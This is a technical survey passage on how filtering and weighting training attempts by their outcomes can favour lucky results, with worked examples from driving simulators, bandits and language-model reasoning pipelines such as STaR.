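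Researchers disagree about whether near misses and serious crashes have similar causes. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, argues that mixed collections of near misses and other safety events probably misrepresent the causes of serious crashes. Knipling is mainly concerned with research on truck drivers' working hours, but the argument applies more widely. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* compared near-crashes of different severities with both crashes and normal driving, and supports using near-crashes of high or moderate severity as surrogates. So a developer should probably grade near misses by severity before counting them.

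Time to collision, a more precise measure, is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a 12-metre gap closing at 8 metres per second gives 1.5 seconds. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) cautions that researchers have no agreed threshold for danger, except at very low values, and that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. It describes such measures as reliable for ranking the severity of encounters but not for estimating the absolute risk of a crash.

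Time to collision also misses the danger in the car-following simulation. If both cars travel at 10 metres per second, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite even when they are 5 metres apart. It drops only once the leading car brakes, which may be too late. Dividing the gap by the following car's speed gives half a second, which reveals the tailgating before the leading car brakes.

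### Planning for cars that don't cooperate

Tailgating is dangerous because of what the leading car might do, even if it never does so in the recorded drives. A planner with a model of how other cars behave can account for this, but Villaflor and colleagues found that the way the planner uses the model matters a great deal.

One method they tested, Trajectory Transformer, learns to predict whole driving records as sequences of situations, actions and rewards. It chooses actions by beam search, which generates several possible continuations, keeps the ones with the highest predicted returns, extends those and repeats. Each continuation includes the other cars' moves as well as the agent's, so the search also selects convenient behaviour by the other cars. In the earlier choice between a gamble (10 or −10) and a steady action (6 or 4), it keeps the continuation in which the gamble wins. Decision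 Transformer makes the same mistake, without a search, when an operator requests the highest return in the records.

Villaflor and colleagues' solution, SPLT Transformer, trains two separate models. The policy model learns up to 16 patterns of behaviour for the agent, such as following closely or hanging back. The world model learns up to 16 patterns of response from everything else, such as the leading car braking or accelerating. The planner then works as follows:

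1. It combines every agent pattern with every world pattern, which gives at most 256 imagined drives.
2. For each agent pattern, it finds the world pattern with the lowest predicted return.
3. It chooses the agent pattern whose worst case is best, takes the first action and plans again at the next step.

In the simple choice, the gamble's worst case is −10 and the steady action's is 4, so this planner takes the steady action. The rule can be too cautious because it ignores averages. For example, it would also reject an action that returned 20 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise, because 3 is less than 4.

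In the car-following simulation, the gain was large:

| Method | Average return | Drives without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% |
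| Best controller in the training data | 78.6 | 100% |

With its default settings, Trajectory Transformer did little better than cloning all the records. A more aggressive search raised its return, but the car sometimes crashed because the model picked a future in which both cars stayed at top speed. A sensible target return prevented Decision Transformer's crashes, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best target "quite arbitrary" and expect it to be very hard to choose without test drives.

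They then ran two more tests in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. In the first, NoCrash, the models learned from autopilots of varying aggressiveness in one town and drove in dense traffic in another. A drive failed if the car crashed, broke a traffic rule or ran out of time. The autopilots failed about 4.5% of the time, so failure was far more common than crashes are on real roads. The second test, Leaderboard, was harder, with lane changes and both city and highway driving. Its training data came from a single autopilot program.

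Villaflor and colleagues also tested Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which estimates action values cautiously and gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage.

| Method | NoCrash: successful drives | Leaderboard: collisions per km | Leaderboard: total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all the records | 95.3% | 4.6 | 51.7 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0% | 3.2 | 55.7 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return | 92.0% | 1.7 | 63.4 |
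| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 96.0% | 1.5 | 70.4 |
| SPLT Transformer | 96.3% | 1.9 | 68.5 |
| IQL | 99.0% | 2.1 | 66.5 |

The NoCrash results are much less clear. The two optimistic methods, Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer, did worse than plain cloning, and Villaflor and colleagues suspect that optimism caused the extra failures. But Decision Transformer's success rate varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs, so its 3-point deficit could be chance. Trajectory Transformer's deficit is more convincing. IQL did best without any separate model of the other cars.

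In Leaderboard, requesting the highest return led to about as many collisions as SPLT Transformer had, and far fewer than cloning. This may be because the records contained few aggressive drives that avoided a crash by luck, since a single autopilot program supplied all the data. The car-following simulation shows clearly that optimism can cause crashes, but the CARLA tests do not establish how much this matters in more varied traffic.

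SPLT Transformer's caution also depends on what its world model has learned. The leading car braked hard in half of the car-following drives, so the model had plenty of examples. If a sudden stop appeared only once in 100,000 recorded trips, a model with only 16 patterns might never represent it, and the planner's worst case would then not include it.

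## Weighting by reward and repeating the filter

A crash filter can only keep or drop a trip, but reward-weighted regression imitates every attempt and gives more weight to those with higher returns. Developers often repeat the process by training a policy, collecting new attempts with it, and filtering or weighting those. How much the training favors lucky attempts depends mainly on the formula that turns returns into weights and on the number of attempts in each round.

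### Weights proportional to the return

Dayan and Hinton published the underlying method in 1997, and Peters and Schaal adapted it to robot control in 2007. The simplest version weights each attempt by its return, which must be positive. The total weight on an action then depends only on how often the behaviour policy took it and on its average return. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) shows that with unlimited data a perfect clone multiplies each action's old probability by Q(s,a)/V(s), just as a success filter does in a yes-or-no task. The spread of an action's returns doesn't affect this update, because the large weights on lucky attempts with that action and the small weights on unlucky ones average out.

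Negative returns can't serve as weights, so they need a correction first, such as adding a constant to every return. In the choice between a gamble (10 or −10) and a steady action (6 or 4), adding 10 makes the clone gamble 40% of the time, as rescaling the returns did earlier. Adding 100 raises the average returns to 100 and 105, and the clone gambles 49% of the time. Any constant that removes the negative returns preserves the ranking of the two actions, but a large one makes the clone choose them almost equally often. A developer who doesn't know the worst possible return may have to add a large constant to be safe. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) notes that such a shift has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the old policy.

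### The bonus that exponential weights give to luck

Exponential weights, exp(Z/β) for a return of Z, avoid this problem because they are positive for any return. Peters and Schaal claimed that an increasing transformation of this kind would leave the best policy unchanged. Štrupl and colleagues disprove that with a choice between two arms. One always pays 1. The other pays 2 a third of the time and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.67. They weight each attempt by 3 to the power of its payoff:

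| | Average payoff | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safe arm | 1 | 3 |
| Risky arm | 0.67 | (9 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 3.67 |

If the behaviour policy picks each arm half the time, the clone picks the risky arm 55% of the time. Repeating the same weighting would raise this to 99% after 23 rounds.

A developer could easily miss this, because the weighted records look better than the originals. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* proves that any positive, increasing weight raises the average return of the weighted attempts, or at least doesn't lower it:

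$$\text{weighted average return} = \operatorname{E}[R] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, f(R))}{\operatorname{E}[f(R)]}$$

Here f(R) is the weight on an attempt with return R. In the two-arm example, weighting raises the average return from 0.83 to 1.35. But part of that gain comes from giving the risky arm's wins more weight than its losses, which a policy can't copy. The clone averages 0.82, slightly less than the policy that produced the data. The same paper warns that fitting a policy to the weighted records may eliminate the whole gain.

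If an action's returns follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its average exponential weight is

$$\operatorname{E}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big] = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}\right]\right)$$

So exponential weighting ranks actions by μ + σ²/(2β) instead of μ. The second term is a bonus for variable returns, and it grows as β shrinks. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) derives the same bonus for β = 1, where it equals half the variance.

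This example reuses the pair of actions from the earlier discussion of high thresholds. The better one averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the worse one averages 4 with a standard deviation of either 2 or 4. The table gives the probability that the clone takes the better action when the behaviour policy chose between them at random.

| β | Both actions equally variable | Worse action twice as variable |
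|---|---|---|
| 12 | 52% | 51% |
| 6 | 54% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 62% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.7% |

Lowering β works like raising a threshold. It helps when luck affects both actions equally, because luck then gives each action the same bonus, which cancels. When the worse action has more variable rewards, the clone chooses the better action at most 51% of the time at any β, and it prefers the worse action whenever β is below 6.

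Researchers in reinforcement learning knew about this bias before language models made the methods popular. Economists use exponential formulas to describe attitudes to risk, and *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) explains that the sign in the exponent decides whether the formula favours steady or variable returns. Exponential weights have the sign that favours variable returns. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that policies fitted to reweighted samples can't handle risk properly when the world is random. But *Particle Value Functions* (2017) suggests that seeking risk may help in a deterministic world, where an agent can repeat a good trajectory exactly.

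de Vries and colleagues tested the bias with a bandit they call the σ-trap. One arm averages 10, and a distractor averages 0 but has much more variable returns. Exponential weighting moved to the distractor faster than any other method they tried. GRPO, which compares each attempt's return with its group's average and doesn't exponentiate, kept finding the good arm, although only if the learning rate shrank as the noise grew.

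Their own method, Follow the Winners, came in between. It repeatedly draws a few attempts from recent records and imitates the best of each batch, so only the order of the returns matters. An enormous win counts no more than a narrow one, which limits the bonus. As the noise grows, the distractor's chance of landing above any given cut-off approaches 50% but can't exceed it. The policy ended up choosing at random, which is bad but much better than always choosing the distractor. Ranking also works even when returns are so extreme that the average exponential weight is infinite.

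### Advantage-weighted regression

Advantage-weighted regression sounds like a cure, since an action's advantage excludes luck by definition. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, weight each recorded action by

$$\exp\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

R is the return that followed the action in that attempt, and V(s) is a learned estimate of the situation's value. R − V(s) differs from the true advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), because R includes all the luck that came after the action. A winning gamble gets an estimated advantage of 10 − 2.5 = +7.5, although its true advantage is −2.5. The advantage-conditioned model of Kumar and colleagues also estimates the advantage from one recorded return, so requesting a high advantage can select lucky gambles too.

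Subtracting V(s) removes the advantage of an easy start. Suppose attempts from an easy start average a return of 20, attempts from a hard start average 10, and both vary by the same amount. With β = 2, the easy start gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much weight as the hard start without the subtraction, and equal weight with it. The subtraction can't change which action the clone is most likely to take in a given situation, because it multiplies every action's weight there by the same number. Peng and colleagues found the subtraction crucial to the method's performance.

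To remove the bonus as well, a developer has to average the returns for each action before exponentiating. The weight is then exp(Q(s,a)/β), and wins and losses cancel before the exponential can exaggerate the wins. de Vries and colleagues point out that methods with a critic, a learned estimate of Q or V, can do this, while methods without one have no such option. For the gamble and the steady action, with β = 5, the choice of weights makes a large difference:

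| Weight on each attempt | Probability of the gamble | Average return of the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Return plus 10 | 40% | 3.0 |
| exp(return / 5) | 58% | 2.1 |
| exp((return − V) / 5) | 58% | 2.1 |
| exp((return − V) / 5), capped at 2 | 38% | 3.1 |
| exp(Q / 5) | 27% | 3.7 |

The behaviour policy averages 2.5, so exponential weights on single returns do harm here, with or without the subtraction.

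Peng and colleagues cap the weights in practice, because very large ones can disrupt training. Judging from the table, a cap can also limit the bonus for luck, since it mostly affects the winning gambles. The researchers also replace part of the recorded return with the estimated value of later situations, a technique called TD(λ), and report somewhat worse results without it. At the junction, for example, the estimated value just after pulling out is 0.5. Using that number in place of the final 0 or 1 would average out the traffic and the driver's later choice before the exponential is applied.

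### People who copy the successful

In economics, Karl Schlag's *Why Imitate, and If So, How?* (1998) studies the same problem in people who repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs. Each person remembers only their own latest payoff and sees the latest choice and payoff of one other person. Schlag looked for rules that raise the average payoff however the payoffs are distributed. Under the best rule he found, a person copies only someone who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did.

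The gamble and the steady action show why the size of the difference matters. When a person who gambled compares results with a person who played safe, the gambler is ahead by 5 points on average half the time and behind by 15 points on average the other half. If people copy anyone who did better, equal numbers switch in each direction, so the gamble stays as popular as before. If they switch with a probability of one twentieth per point of difference, 25% of the safe players who see a win switch, and 75% of the gamblers who lose switch. The steady action then gains followers at a rate proportional to the difference in average payoffs, as it does with weights proportional to the return.

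In *Imitation and Luck* (2009), Theo Offerman and Andrew Schotter let laboratory participants see what earlier participants had chosen and earned before making a similar decision. Earnings depended partly on chance, and participants tended to copy the highest earners, who had often taken large risks and been lucky. This behavior is closer to cloning the top few percent of attempts than to following Schlag's rule.

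### Repeating an exact filter

A second round starts from the policy that the first one produced. In a task with one choice, repeating a success filter k times gives

$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,Q(a)^k$$

Each round multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by the ratio of their success rates, so small differences compound slowly. The table assumes a policy that initially chooses at random and gets unlimited attempts in every round.

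| Success rates of the two actions | Odds multiply each round by | Rounds until the better action reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 9 | 3 |
| 20% and 10% | 2 | 7 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.5 | 12 |
| 90% and 80% | 1.125 | 40 |
| 50.5% and 49.5% | 1.02 | 230 |

The last row is Russo's bandit, in which a single pass achieves only 1% of the possible improvement. After 100 rounds the clone picks the better arm 88% of the time.

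Repeating the filter also removes the bias toward common actions, which no choice of target return could fix. When the good action succeeded 90% of the time but made up only 10% of the records, one pass raised its share to 50%. A second raises it to 90% and a third to nearly 99%. However, each round needs new attempts by the latest policy. Filtering the same records again changes nothing, because every attempt left after the first pass was a success.

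New attempts also let the values catch up with the policy's improved habits. The junction driver's first clone pulled out less often than the driver had, but later rounds reverse this:

| Rounds | Pulls out | Accelerates after pulling out | Gets across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 42% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 46% | 99% | 79% |
| 3 | 52% | 99.9% | 80% |
| 20 | 99% | 100% | 90% |

Once the clone accelerates reliably, pulling out succeeds more often than waiting, so the filter starts to favour it.

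### What the convergence proofs assume

Štrupl and colleagues prove that, for tasks of any length, repeated weighting by the return converges to the best possible policy if every reward is positive, the initial policy gives every action some probability, and each update uses the exact values of Q and V. If the numbers of situations and actions are finite, the policy's shortfall from the best possible expected return eventually shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, it may shrink more slowly.

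They illustrated the result on a small grid of four rooms, where an agent has to walk from one corner to the opposite one. The average of 100 runs improved smoothly, but the program computed the values from its knowledge of the grid instead of estimating them from lucky and unlucky attempts.

Brun and Sun allow the initial policy to leave some actions out, and prove that the process then reaches the best policy that uses only the actions the initial policy sometimes took. They also show how long this takes, whereas the geometric rate of Štrupl and colleagues begins only after an unspecified number of rounds. For a single choice, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best success rate grows in proportion to log(1/ε). In Russo's bandit, their formula guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.0001 after 461 rounds, which is reasonably close to the 230 actually needed.

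For longer tasks in which later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun's limit on the number of rounds grows in proportion to (1/ε)ᵖ, and the exponent p can be very large. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by 10%, and the initial policy's best action in every situation is worth at least half the maximum. Their formula then gives an exponent of about 98, so under this guarantee, getting within 0.1 of the best value could take more than 10⁹⁸ rounds. Brun and Sun expect typical problems to go faster, but their proof doesn't give developers a useful estimate of how long training will take. Standard planning methods that are also given the exact values need a number of rounds at most proportional to log(1/ε).

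These proofs apply only to whatever the weights measure. In the 60/40 example, the judge that passed half the failures that followed the worse action made the policy slightly worse in one round. After 30 rounds, the policy took the worse action 99% of the time and succeeded in 40% of its attempts.

### When chance settles the matter first

Exact rounds never remove an action completely, but rounds with limited data can. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each round trains the clone on K successful attempts. If the current policy uses one action in a share p of its attempts, the K successful attempts will rarely contain exactly that share. The clone copies the share they do contain, and the next round starts from that share.

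The product p(1 − p) measures how mixed the policy is. It is largest when both actions are equally common and falls to zero when one disappears. On average, each round reduces it by a fixed fraction:

$$\operatorname{E}\big[p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})\big] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)p\,(1-p)$$

To see why, we can draw two actions from the new clone. With probability 1/K, both come from the same kept example, so they match. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two draws from the old policy.

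Starting from an even mix, one of the two actions disappears after about 1.4K rounds on average, where K is the number of examples kept per round. If K is 20, that is about 28 rounds. The policy succeeds as often as before, so the loss doesn't show up in its score. Further filtering can't bring the lost action back, even if it would have worked better on some other task.

The same process can eliminate the better action when the difference in skill is small. Population geneticists use this mathematics to describe how a slightly harmful gene can take over a small population. Their standard approximation gives the following results for Russo's bandit, starting from an even mix:

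| Successes kept per round | Chance that the worse arm takes over for good |
|---|---|
| 20 | 40% |
| 50 | 27% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 200 | 2% |
| 1,000 | Negligible |

With 100 successes per round, one arm typically disappears well before the 230 rounds the better arm would need to reach 99% without sampling noise. In the 60/40 example, 20 successes per round are enough to keep the risk of losing the better action well below 1%, because the filter shifts the mix towards that action much more strongly than chance shifts it either way.

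A language model may have thousands of examples in total but only a handful of correct answers to each question. If a question has four correct answers and two equally good methods of solving it, then by this calculation one method disappears after five or six rounds. The loss may be slower in a real model, which shares what it learns across questions and doesn't reproduce its examples exactly. Advantage-weighted regression and Follow the Winners also slow the loss by keeping attempts from earlier rounds in the training set, so that each new clone learns from more examples.

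de Vries and colleagues ran into a different small-sample problem when they trained a language model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The method drew five stored attempts at a time and imitated the best three. Attempts either succeeded or failed, so a batch with fewer than three successes had to include failures. If 40% of the stored attempts are successes, this happens in 68% of batches. The model's success rate peaked at about 40% and then collapsed, since each drop put more failures into the next round's examples. Imitating only the best one or two attempts from each batch worked about as well as more elaborate methods.

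### Expert iteration

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), using the board game Hex. A tree search looks for a good move in each position. It simulates many continuations, averages the results for each move, and simulates the moves with better averages more often. A neural network then learns to imitate the search. In the next round the network guides the search, which makes the search stronger and gives the network better moves to copy.

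Hex involves no chance, but one simulated game can still mislead because its result depends on all the later moves. Averaging over many games removes most of that luck before the network is trained. Suppose two moves win 60% and 40% of simulated games. A filter that uses one game per decision produces a clone that picks the better move 60% of the time. A search that simulates 100 games for each move ranks them wrongly about 0.2% of the time, so nearly every training example shows the network the better move. The exact success filter would need more than a dozen rounds to reach that accuracy.

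Language-model versions of expert iteration usually check each complete answer only once. De Vries and colleagues group three of them with their own method. RAFT keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, ReST raises its threshold over successive rounds, and STaR selects correct answers. All three can produce many samples, but they use them to find a good outcome rather than to estimate an action's average result.

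More samples can then make the clone worse. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the choice between the gamble and the steady action, picking at random each time, and keeps the attempt with the highest return. At least one of the eight attempts is a winning gamble 90% of the time, so the clone gambles 90% of the time. If the agent instead makes four attempts with each action and keeps the action with the higher average, it chooses the gamble only 19% of the time. With more attempts, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches zero.

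Tree search can average outcomes because a program can return to the same position as often as it likes, but a driver can't replay a junction with the same traffic. De Vries and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for software agents that work on live systems. An agent changes the system while investigating a security breach, and restoring the original state for another attempt may be impractical.

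### Relabelling attempts with the goals they reached

Relabelling, a method for learning several tasks from shared records, treats each attempt as a demonstration for whatever goal it reached. This makes every attempt usable, but it also turns attempts that reached a goal by accident into demonstrations of how to reach it.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a minimal example with two goals and two actions. Each action leads to its own goal with probability, say, 60%, and otherwise to the other goal. The best policy always takes the action that matches the requested goal, and it succeeds 60% of the time.

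Suppose training starts from this best policy, with requests for each goal equally common. Of the attempts that reach the first goal, 60% were aimed at it, and the other 40% were aimed at the second goal and missed. Relabelling treats both groups as equally good demonstrations, so the new policy takes the right action only 60% of the time. Its success rate drops to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

More rounds don't help, because each round first pools the attempts for both goals. An ordinary success filter would multiply the odds of the right action by 1.5 every round, but here half the pooled attempts use each action, whatever the policy has learned. Each round therefore starts from an even mix and ends with a 60% chance of the right action. Štrupl and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 10,000 attempts per round.

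Eysenbach and colleagues, who traced the problem to this pooling, prove that repeated rounds can make a policy steadily worse. In one test, with three tasks and three actions, repetition produced the best policy for one task but left the other two with worse policies than they started with. In another, an agent moved around a plane with two goals, one requested nine times as often as the other. The agent learned to reach the common goal almost perfectly but did poorly on the rare one, because most of the pooled attempts were heading for the common goal.

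A developer who cares about only one goal can avoid the problem by always requesting that goal when collecting data. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second model on the pooled actions without goal labels. They divide the first model's probabilities by the second's to measure how much each action helps with a goal, then multiply the result by the old policy for that goal to preserve what it had already learned. In the 60% example, the best policy would then remain optimal.

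On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, this correction improved the median result by 3%. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues made some actions much more common than others in the data, and 62% when they did the same with goals. They suggest that the standard tasks may happen to be easy for relabelling because their data is evenly spread.

It also helps that many benchmarks are nearly deterministic. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that relabelling comes close to the best policy when the environment is close enough to deterministic. Their analysis also covers a version of Online Decision Transformers, which continue to learn from new attempts. In more random environments, they show that a tiny shift in the environment's probabilities can abruptly change how often the policy reaches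 its goals. In his original 2019 proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber recommended this kind of training only for deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns in the others.

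## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Filters for reasoning usually check only the final answer. A model can get that answer by guessing, by remembering it or by making two mistakes that cancel out, and the filter then keeps the whole explanation as an example of good reasoning. Filtering can therefore fail for language models even though adding a particular word to a text always produces the same new text.

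### From STaR to current pipelines

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, set out an early version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning for reasoning. They had thousands of questions with answers but almost no written-out reasoning, so their method has the model write its own:

1. The prompt shows the model about ten questions with worked reasoning, then a new question. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
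2. A program compares the answer with the key and discards the reasoning if the answer is wrong.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program reveals the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model's new answer matches, its reasoning joins the training set without the hint, as if the model had worked it out unaided.
4. The developers fine-tune the original model on everything that survived, use the new model to answer the questions again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

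The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It reached 72.5% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. A copy trained to answer without reasoning reached 60.0%, and a model 30 times larger, also trained to answer without reasoning, reached 73.0%.

Step 3 is there because the loop otherwise stops improving once the model solves no new questions. But it also nearly disables the filter, since a model that has seen the answer can repeat it even when its reasoning doesn't support it. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing the answer improves the reasoning. They gave four models the correct answers and asked them to find faulty steps in written solutions. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the answers made no significant difference. When the models wrote their own reasoning with the answers in hand,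 its quality scores rose for all four on one dataset but showed no consistent change on two others. Hints still helped STaR by supplying reasoning for an extra 8.5% of the commonsense training questions. Without them, accuracy was 68.8%.

Later versions of STaR handle wrong solutions differently. V-STaR uses them to train a verifier, which then chooses among the model's answers. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that this improves accuracy by 4% to 17% on mathematics and code. Other versions stayed closer to the original, and *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) groups two of them with STaR as a single approach based on sampling and verification.

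Several recent pipelines draw multiple answers to each question instead of giving hints. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) drew 16 per problem from one model to train another. *Aryabhata* (Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma, 2025) used four per problem to train a model for India's engineering entrance exam. Tencent's robotics team used a model to grade reasoning and reject shortcuts, repetition and steps that the image didn't support.

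### How many kept answers are lucky

Zelikman and colleagues recognized that a model can guess the right answer despite faulty reasoning. In their arithmetic tests, faulty reasoning almost always led to a wrong answer. But on a five-option question, a random choice is right 20% of the time, and simple tricks such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question raise this to about 30%. They warn that tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no decisions, "yield many poor rationales", and they call filtering out the bad reasoning an open problem.

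A short calculation shows how bad this can get. Let k be the fraction of attempts with sound reasoning, which we assume always reaches the right answer. Let g be the chance that an unsound attempt matches the key anyway. With four options and k = 20%, 1,000 attempts include 200 sound ones and 800 unsound ones. A quarter of the unsound attempts, another 200, also match the key, so half of the 400 kept answers are lucky. In general,

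$$\text{lucky share} = \frac{(1-k)\,g}{k + (1-k)\,g}$$

| Answer format | g | Lucky share if k = 50% | If k = 20% | If k = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 33% | 67% | 96% |
| Four options | 25% | 20% | 50% | 92% |
| Five options | 20% | 17% | 44% | 91% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5% |

A developer sees only the accuracy, k + (1 − k)g, but can estimate k by assuming a value for g. GPT-J scored 36.6% on CommonsenseQA before any training. If unsound attempts were right 20% of the time, about 43% of its correct answers were lucky; if they were right 30% of the time, about 74% were. At the final accuracy of 72.5%, the same two assumptions give 9% and 16%. These estimates are rough because real reasoning is often partly sound, but they suggest that lucky answers made up a large share of STaR's early training data and a smaller share in later rounds.

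The reasoning seems to have improved too. Zelikman and colleagues took questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training, and asked 20 people to rank the explanations. They were 30% more likely to prefer the explanation from the trained model. This fits the earlier result that luck affecting every action equally only weakens a filter. Some flaws remained, though, including a recurring type of explanation that consists only of claims that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it.

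Drawing more samples makes a lucky answer more likely. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 68% chance of at least one right answer in four tries, and a 99% chance in 16. Zelikman and colleagues tried drawing more samples, with more randomness, instead of giving hints, and the resulting models were consistently worse. In arithmetic, the written working became nonsensical and progress stalled.

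Rastogi and colleagues made guessing harder by removing the answer options from their questions. They also dropped questions that made no sense without options, such as "which of the following is true". Their model failed all four tries on 31,470 of the roughly 130,000 remaining questions. If those had all been four-option questions, blind guessing would have reached the right answer at least once in four tries on about 21,500 of them.

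Open answers don't always keep g small, because a model may recall the answer instead of deriving it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied solutions that go through confused or invalid steps and then suddenly state the right result. They had a 4-billion-parameter model answer competition problems without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. Depending on the benchmark, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems. One of the four benchmarks was AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

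The figure was 83% for problems with these miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. Mang and colleagues think the model memorised many of the answers before this training began, although they describe the evidence as correlational. Even occasional recall can greatly raise the lucky share on hard problems. If unsound attempts reach the right number one time in 20, the lucky share at k = 2% is 71% instead of 5%.

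As with the guessed digit of π, only other questions can expose a remembered answer.

### Measured rates of flawed reasoning

Recent studies give very different figures for how often a correct answer hides flawed reasoning:

| Study | Models and problems | Who judged the steps | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues, 2026 | Three frontier models, hard physics | Physicists and language models, with a final human decision | 24 of 154 (16%) |
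| Mang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-5, selected hard mathematics | Human experts | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| Mang and colleagues, 2025 | o4-mini, same problem set | Human experts | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Yue and Qu, 2026 | A 7-billion-parameter model, hard geometry | GPT-5.4, with human spot checks | 181 of 195 (93%) |

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions with open answers. Of 154 solutions, 24 contained mistakes, most of them harmless. Eight were in an approach that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions.

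One of those two solutions was to a question about whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the amplitude falls. The answer was correct, but only because the added mass also lowers the frequency. In the other, the model counted how many values lie below 14. It wrongly treated two of them as identical, but both were below 14, so the count was still right.

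These two cases give a rough estimate of g for strong models on open questions. If we count the 83 wrong answers and these two lucky ones as the unsound attempts, 2 of 85 matched the key, or about 2%. The labels are uncertain. Physicists checked 174 of the 237 solutions and agreed with the language models 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

Yeadon and colleagues also found that 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective. A filter using a wrong key would discard good solutions and keep any that reached the same wrong result, because of a systematic flaw in the judge rather than luck.

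Mang and colleagues' figures come from 32 problems chosen because they tend to produce flawed solutions. Their small model had answered each problem correctly at least once in 32 tries, but every correct answer had come from bad reasoning. The rates would presumably be lower on ordinary problems.

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, report by far the highest rate of faulty reasoning behind correct answers. The solutions came from a model that had been trained on solutions filtered for correct answers. GPT-5.4 judged one correct-answer solution to each of 195 problems, accepting 12, rejecting 181 and marking two as uncertain. Typical faults were invented geometric relations and theorems applied where their conditions didn't hold. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, but about 12% of the rejections involved facts about the diagram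 that the text didn't settle, so GPT-5.4 may have wrongly rejected some of those solutions. Yue and Qu selected the solutions for the audit and warn against treating the result as a general rate.

Some of the spread comes from differences in strictness. The automated judge in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) is instructed to mark a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, and skipped steps count as flaws along with random guessing. The largest category in Mang and colleagues' classification is the unchecked precondition, such as dividing by x without first ruling out x = 0. A careful teacher would deduct a mark for that, but it isn't luck in the same sense as their example of cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

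*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an intermediate case. A model calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still gave the right final answer. The study also found that general-purpose models skipped steps and made logical errors more often than mathematics models on hard problems, so their rate of correct answers with flawed reasoning was much higher on AIME.

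### Does removing flawed reasoning help?

The clearest gain comes from an experiment that changed the reward instead of the filter. Mang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model. One received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The other's reward was a score from 0 to 10 that a judge gave its whole solution, using a marking scheme written for that problem.

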